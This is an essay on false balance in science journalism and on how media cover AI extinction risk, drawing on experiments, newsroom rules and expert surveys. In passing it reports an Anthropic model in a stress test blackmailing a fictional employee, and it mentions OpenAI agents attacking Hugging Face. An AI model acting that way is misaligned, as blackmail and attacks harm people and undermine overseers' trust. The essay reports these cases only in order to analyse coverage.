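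Koehler then ran a similar study with 393 people, using the views of a panel of economists from leading American universities. Each person saw how the panel had divided on one of four statements. On one, 93% of the economists agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than policies such as fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed. On another, 38% agreed that a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find a job, and 36% disagreed. Some people also read a comment from one economist on each side. The comments made people see less consensus where the economists nearly all agreed, but made little difference where they were split. On the high-consensus statements, the comments also made people less likely to think the economists agreed enough to guide government policy.

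Koehler suggests four possible explanations:

- People may not allow for the fact that the researcher picked the dissenter *because* he or she disagreed.
- Seeing two sides may pull people's estimates toward an even split.
- The conflict may leave people feeling generally uncertain.
- The two comments may cancel each other out and dilute the more useful information in the table.

He thinks dilution is less likely, because two moderate, non-conflicting excerpts didn't blur people's judgements in the same way. This is weak evidence, since people who read them scored between the other two groups and didn't differ significantly from either.

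Koehler recounts that earlier experiments had mixed results. Dixon, Clarke and colleagues found that balanced articles about the discredited link between vaccines and autism made readers think experts were more divided. Corbett and Durfee found no reliable effect from adding a comment by a dissenting expert. Jensen and Hurley found that reading pairs of conflicting articles increased people's uncertainty on one issue and reduced it on another.

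Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, tested how a falsely balanced article about climate change affected Americans. People who hadn't read it guessed that 68.9% of climate scientists agreed that humans were causing global warming, and those who had guessed 63.5%. The true figure is about 97%, so one article widened a gap of 28 points by about five. Years of such coverage could have helped create the original gap, but an experiment with a single article can't show whether it did. The article had no significant effect on whether people themselves accepted human-caused warming.

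### Which remedies work

Dunwoody recommends *weight-of-evidence reporting*, which means presenting the competing views and saying where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies. Reporters don't have to decide what is true, but they do have to find out what most experts think. Her example is a 2005 story in *Science* about whether global warming could shut down the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north. The story included scientists who still saw a shutdown as a major concern, but made clear that most of the experts expected the currents to slow, not collapse.

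A broadcaster could try to show the weight of evidence by inviting more guests from the better-supported side. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, tested this in three experiments with 887 people, nearly all students at German universities. Participants read about an invented disease and a recommended vaccine, then watched a mock television debate. In some versions, three advocates of vaccination faced three deniers, and in others five advocates faced one denier.

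Watching the debate made the students less favourable to the vaccine, and outnumbering the denier had no reliable benefit. In the first experiment, it seemed to help slightly when an advocate answered the denier's claims, but not in the two larger experiments. It made no clear difference even when all the guests spoke. About 80% or more of the students remembered how many guests were on each side, so they hadn't simply missed this.

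A warning worked better in the second and third experiments. Students who first read a short explanation of false balance lost less confidence in the vaccine after the debate, and their intention to get it fell less. The warning accounted for only about 2% to 4% of the variation in how these measures changed, after allowing for the other factors. It protected general attitudes to the vaccine in one experiment but not clearly in the other. Having an advocate rebut the denier's claims had a considerably larger effect, accounting for about 8% to 15% of the variation in confidence and intention.

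Telling people what most experts think has also worked. Imundo (2021) ran three experiments on climate change with the psychologist David Rapp. Contrarian arguments lowered people's estimates of expert consensus, even when presented with a mainstream view and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. The estimates didn't drop when people then read a statement of the broader consensus, and in some cases they ended up higher. In Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change*, Rapp compares the situation to 99 doctors recommending life-saving surgery and one disagreeing. Most patients would follow the 99, but they can't if they hear from only one doctor on each side.

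Cook and colleagues found something similar when they gave people the information before the balanced article. A warning about false balance, with an explanation of how the tobacco industry had staged a fake debate, brought perceived consensus back to 70.0%. A plain account of studies showing 97% agreement raised it to 86.1%.

A plain statement helped a lot, while Koehler's exact counts failed to protect people. One reason may be that a table is less vivid than a person's comment, and readers have to work out what the table means. Koehler cites an experiment by Dixon and colleagues in which figures on expert agreement offset false balance more when they appeared with a photograph of scientists.

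The designs of the experiments probably explain more of the difference. Everyone in Koehler's studies saw the counts, so his results show that comments can distort judgement even when readers have the counts. No group read the comments without the counts, so the counts may still have prevented a much larger error. Cook and colleagues' participants greatly underestimated the consensus at first, so a statement of it could teach them something new, whereas Koehler's control group had already seen the right answer.

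### The newsroom rules

Several broadcasters now have rules against false balance. The BBC Trust, then the BBC's governing body, examined the problem in its *Review of impartiality and accuracy of the BBC’s coverage of science* (2011). The geneticist Steve Jones, who wrote the review's independent assessment, praised the coverage overall but criticised an "over-rigid" approach to impartiality that gave marginal opinions too much attention. His examples included claims about the safety of the MMR vaccine and genetically modified crops, and about whether humans were changing the climate. The Trust agreed that programmes should avoid a false balance between well-established fact and opinion. Jones complained three years later that the BBC was still making the same mistakes, as Ponsford (2014) reported in *‘BBC News sticking two fingers up to management’ says prof*.

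The BBC's 2025 guidelines state that "false equivalence does not achieve impartiality and should be avoided". Programmes needn't give minority views, or views with less evidence behind them, the same prominence as better-supported ones. But the guidelines also commit the BBC to including every significant strand of thought in its output as a whole.

In the United States, NPR's *Fairness Principle*, part of the public broadcaster's ethics handbook, tells journalists to be "fair to the truth". If the evidence in a controversy weighs heavily on one side, they must say so. The press critic Jay Rosen noted on his blog PressThink that NPR's previous code, from 2003, contained nothing like this.

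One worry is that such rules could shut out dissenters who later prove right. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium was usually responsible, and they won a Nobel Prize for this work in 2005. A newsroom that ignored minority views would have kept their idea from the public, but a weight-of-evidence story would have explained it and added that most specialists then disagreed.

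Even so, that sentence about most specialists would have made readers less likely to believe Marshall and Warren. In the experiments on climate change and vaccines, success means moving people toward the expert view, which is an improvement only if the experts are right. They usually are when the evidence is strong, so the rule should mislead people less often than equal treatment would. It probably does the most harm when a correct dissenter needs public pressure to get anything done, as may have been true of the early warnings about leaded petrol.

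Reporters who stop balancing experts with opposing views still need a way to scrutinise those experts. Researchers at Imperial College London analysed BBC output for the 2011 review and found that only a minority of the coverage included cautionary comments about scientific claims. Three-quarters of the broadcast news items about research covered work that an institution had promoted with a press release. The Trust therefore quoted Jones's remark that "the expert is sometimes wrong" and warned against excluding critical opinion.

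## Charges of false balance in coverage of AI risk

Critics accuse the media of taking warnings of extinction from AI too seriously, and it is possible to accuse them of the opposite. A charge of false balance in either direction needs four premises:

1. The dispute is about a matter of fact.
2. The evidence or expert opinion clearly favours one side.
3. The coverage gives the sides similar weight.
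4. Audiences come away with a mistaken idea of the evidence or of what experts think.

Newspaper coverage of the causes of global warming satisfied the first three premises in the later years that Boykoff and Boykoff studied, and experiments support the fourth. How likely AI is to cause extinction is also a factual question, but nobody can check the answer yet, so the second premise is hard to establish.

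### The dispute over *The AI Doc*

The documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened in March 2026. In it, co-director Daniel Roher, who is about to become a father, asks prominent people in AI whether this is a terrible time to have a child. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the communication researcher who co-wrote the earlier paper on "technopanic", reviewed the film for Techdirt in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*. She argues that it gives baseless predictions of doom the same standing as serious expertise.

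Her main example is that the film puts Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, next to Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom she describes as the author of a Harry Potter fanfic. Yudkowsky also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. Li has the stronger credentials of the two, but Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose credentials are as good as anyone's, signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Yann LeCun, who is similarly eminent, puts the risk at effectively zero, so comparing credentials can't settle who is right.

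It's also unclear which credentials matter. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but knew little about basic AI safety concepts, and that those who knew least were the least worried. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn them.

The third premise is doubtful too. Roher interviews people who fear extinction, but also critics of AI's present harms, enthusiasts, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Weiss-Blatt complains that the alarming predictions come first and that the film ends with a call to action from Tristan Harris, a campaigner whom it presents as a moderate. She concludes that it gives "disproportionate authority" to people who spread panic. If she is right, the film is one-sided and needs more balance.

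Much of the review is about accuracy. In the film, the AI safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish says an Anthropic model learned "on its own" to blackmail a fictional employee. Weiss-Blatt replies that the researchers put the model under strong pressure and tried hundreds of prompts to get that result. She adds that the blackmail story is one of the details reviewers of the film repeat most often, which is some evidence that it misled people. Misleading viewers this way would be a fault however much time the film gave each side.

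Weiss-Blatt's other corrections have less to do with extinction. The journalist Karen Hao warns in the film that data centres could leave people without drinking water. Weiss-Blatt points out that data centres in Maricopa County, Arizona, used about 905 million gallons in a year, compared with 29 billion for the county's golf courses. This is a reason to doubt the water claim, but it has no bearing on whether AI could kill everyone. The film also claims that selling a sandwich is more regulated than developing AI. Weiss-Blatt calls this false because consumer protection, privacy and many other laws already apply to AI. Her reply shows that AI is not beyond the law, but it is weaker against a claim about *developing* AI, since most of the laws she lists govern how companies use a system or treat customers.

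Weiss-Blatt also objects that the film doesn't disclose its interviewees' interests and more extreme views. Harris's Center for Humane Technology received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extinction risk, and Yudkowsky has written that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Viewers would probably want to know both facts, but a grant is a reason to check a claim, not evidence that it's false. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she advises reporters to ask who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for their work. Reporters should ask the same about reassurances, especially from people who sell AI.

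### The opposite charge

The reverse charge would be that reporters give sceptics too much weight, or treat warnings as fringe although leading researchers support them. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues come close to making this charge in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), where they observe that the popular media sometimes cover criticism of existential risk extensively, while hardly any scholarly work develops it rigorously. But they respond by examining the sceptics' arguments in detail, and don't ask reporters to quote sceptics less.

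A shortage of scholarly papers by sceptics wouldn't show that the other side has better evidence. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Some simply assumed that machines would become conscious. Bareis and colleagues aren't neutral either, since they want attention to move to how companies and governments use AI now, but their review gives a reason not to count each paper as a piece of evidence.

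The charge would be fair against a story that misreported expert opinion by saying that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk. Katja Grace, who leads a long-running survey of AI researchers, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people have often assumed or stated this. Quoting LeCun in a story about Hinton's warnings is different, since both are leading researchers and they disagree.

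### Extinction or present harms

Another common complaint is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is doing now. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, the bioethicist Nancy Jecker blames technology leaders and the reporters who invite them to predict disaster. She would rather hear about discrimination by algorithms, AI-generated child sexual abuse material and exploited workers. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI companies promote distant dangers to avoid regulation of current ones. He notes that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the 2023 warning about extinction in a speech, praised the industry's voluntary rules seconds later, and within months was pushing to weaken the EU's AI Act.

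Coverage that makes people choose between worrying about biased algorithms and worrying about extinction presents a false choice, because AI could be discriminating against job applicants today and also cause a catastrophe later. It isn't false balance, though, because people who warn about different problems may agree on all the facts and disagree only about which problem should come first.

Whether concern about extinction crowds out concern about AI's present harms is a factual question. Swoboda and colleagues break the distraction argument into steps. The argument holds that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, helps companies focus discussion on the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. It claims that these effects draw attention away from present harms.

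Swoboda and colleagues find the argument largely unsupported. For example, the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment. California's governor also signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. Their examples are selective, and one of them, Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute. But Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly a sequence of events, which doesn't show that the warnings caused the weaker rules.

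Swoboda and colleagues concede that there is still some competition for attention. A film has a fixed length and a newspaper has one front page. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), John Mecklin, the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, has argued for covering existential threats first because otherwise "there won't be a civilization" left to deal with the other issues. His argument makes sense for a real threat, but it doesn't help an editor decide how probable a threat must be to come first.

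### What experts think

The best-known figure for the risk comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. The research group AI Impacts ran the survey in October 2023, and 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues took part. One question asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5%, but some people gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

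About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that he declined because he thought many of the questions came from a "doomer" perspective. Grace replies that the invitation didn't mention risk and that the median was still 5% among respondents who had given the subject little thought. This is good evidence that the result didn't come from people already worried about AI risk, but it also means that many of the estimates came from people who had hardly considered the question.

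Self-selection can matter a great deal. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a Harvard event about the risk, the audience's average answer to a similar question was 50.5%.

A newer and larger survey seems to contradict the 2023 one. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed responses from 4,260 researchers in mid-2024. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk, and 4.0% mentioned keeping AI aligned with human values or under control. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Karanam, who did most of the coding, calls the result "a clear corrective to the media hype" in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

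But the two surveys are compatible. A researcher who thinks extinction has a 5% chance may still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. Nearly 90% of the answers didn't mention malicious use either, but that doesn't mean researchers think it unlikely. The 3.4% figure shows that extinction is rarely the *main* worry, not how many researchers think it could happen. Also, only about 4% of the people invited were included in the analysis, and they answered two years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

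In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can revise their answers. The panel included academics, policymakers, staff of government AI safety institutes and risk managers from large companies, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, assuming no new safeguards, was at least 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or designing weapons. Its 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% measures uncertainty about the panel's average, and individual experts may have differed far more.

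These numbers sound much more alarming than 5%, but they describe a much less extreme outcome. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something as hard to measure as a collapse of democratic norms. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a far higher threshold, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Saeri and colleagues also had experts rate only the risks they knew well, and specialists may overrate their own subject. When all the experts chose their top three concerns from the full list, only 26.8% included the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks.

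The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts. In May and June 2026, it asked them how likely it is that, by 2100, an AI catastrophe will kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. The term "expert" is broad here, since LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that only 63 of the 277 experts in an earlier round were computer scientists, while 97 worked at policy think tanks.

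A median can also hide a deep split. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an older project that brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Because of how the participants were chosen, these figures show how far apart the camps can be but not how many experts belong to each.

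Expert opinion doesn't clearly favour either the people who take extinction seriously or those who consider it very unlikely, so the second premise fails for the general dispute. It holds for some narrower claims. The view that extinction is nearly certain is a minority one, since half of the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a probability of 5% or less. A film that presented that view as typical would mislead people, as would a report that dismissed the whole subject as science fiction.

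### How AI differs from climate change

The 97% agreement among climate scientists concerns warming that is already happening and has been measured for decades, and the IPCC regularly assesses the research. Researchers also measure trends in AI, including models' test scores, but they have no agreed way to turn a test score into a probability of extinction. Bareis and colleagues argue that people can judge how plausible it is that AI will escape human control, but cannot currently prove or disprove such scenarios.

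The International AI Safety Report is the nearest counterpart to the IPCC's assessments. Saeri and colleagues describe it as cataloguing threats ranging from algorithmic bias to a catastrophic loss of control. Reporters can use it to find out which dangers experts have identified and the evidence for each. But a danger's inclusion doesn't show that it's likely or that most experts expect it, so reporters can't cite the report the way they cite the 97% figure in climate coverage.

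### What AI news looks like

Research on AI news doesn't suggest that too much balance is the main problem. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen cites Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues' review of 30 studies, which found that coverage was mostly positive and treated AI as an economic story. In a 2018 study of British news, nearly 60% of articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

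Most of this research predates ChatGPT. Weiss-Blatt cites an analysis of British headlines from early 2023 in which only 13% were about positive uses of AI, and many of the rest warned of impending danger. Both findings may be right, because the tone probably changed. Reporters can also accept large claims about AI's powers without checking them, both in stories about miraculous products and in stories about imminent doom.

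*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, a later study by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, includes coverage from after ChatGPT's release. The researchers collected 31,252 articles from January 2022 to October 2024 in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find the 12,385 that reported harm from AI and to sort the harms into seven categories. Social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of these articles in South Africa but only 25.1% in Israel. Safety failures and limitations appeared in 20.0% of the American articles, but that category includes both extinction and ordinary problems such as unreliable chatbots.

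The political differences in the American articles were sometimes larger. Right-wing outlets mentioned malicious use of AI in 43.1% of their articles, compared with 36.2% for left-wing outlets, and each side accused the other of using AI to push its politics. In coverage of safety failures, left-wing outlets concentrated on unreliable systems, and right-wing outlets on mass harm and extinction. Readers on the two sides may therefore think of quite different dangers when they hear "AI risk", even if neither side's outlets balance opposing views. The sample leaves out paywalled articles, so it may not represent newspapers that charge for access.

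Allaham and colleagues recorded which risks articles mentioned, not whether the articles gave believers and sceptics equal space. Testing the third premise would require coding articles as Boykoff and Boykoff did, with a separate code for each disputed question.

### Reporting a split

Weight-of-evidence reporting is still useful when experts disagree. It then means reporting the spread of expert opinion, which differs from one question to the next. A reporter can separate four questions that a debate between a "doomer" and a sceptic tends to mix up.

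Swoboda and colleagues describe two main routes to extinction: people could misuse AI, for instance to make biological weapons, or AI could pursue goals that conflict with human survival. An expert may accept one route and reject the other. Many sceptics don't say that extinction is impossible. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell calls the idea that AI could get out of control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative", so she disagrees with Hinton mainly about likelihood.

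A probability estimate means little unless the reporter also says what outcome it refers to, by what date, and who gave it. "Experts see a 10% chance of catastrophe" could refer to $100 billion in losses by 2030 or to the deaths of 800 million people by 2100. The range of expert estimates matters as well. In Koehler's experiments, quoting one expert on each side did little harm when the experts were split. But a story that quotes only LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, leaves out everyone in between, including the median researcher.

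The researchers in the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than the previous year's estimate. Because forecasts can change this much in a year, journalists should state when a forecast was made, as well as the period it covers. If AI progresses rapidly, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity at 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100.

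Forecasts of AI risk can't settle what governments should do. Someone who puts the risk at 1% may want a moratorium because the stakes are so high, while someone who puts it at 20% may oppose one because less careful developers would carry on. As with climate policy, a story that quotes people for and against a moratorium is reporting a political disagreement, as long as it doesn't present their forecasts as better supported than they are.
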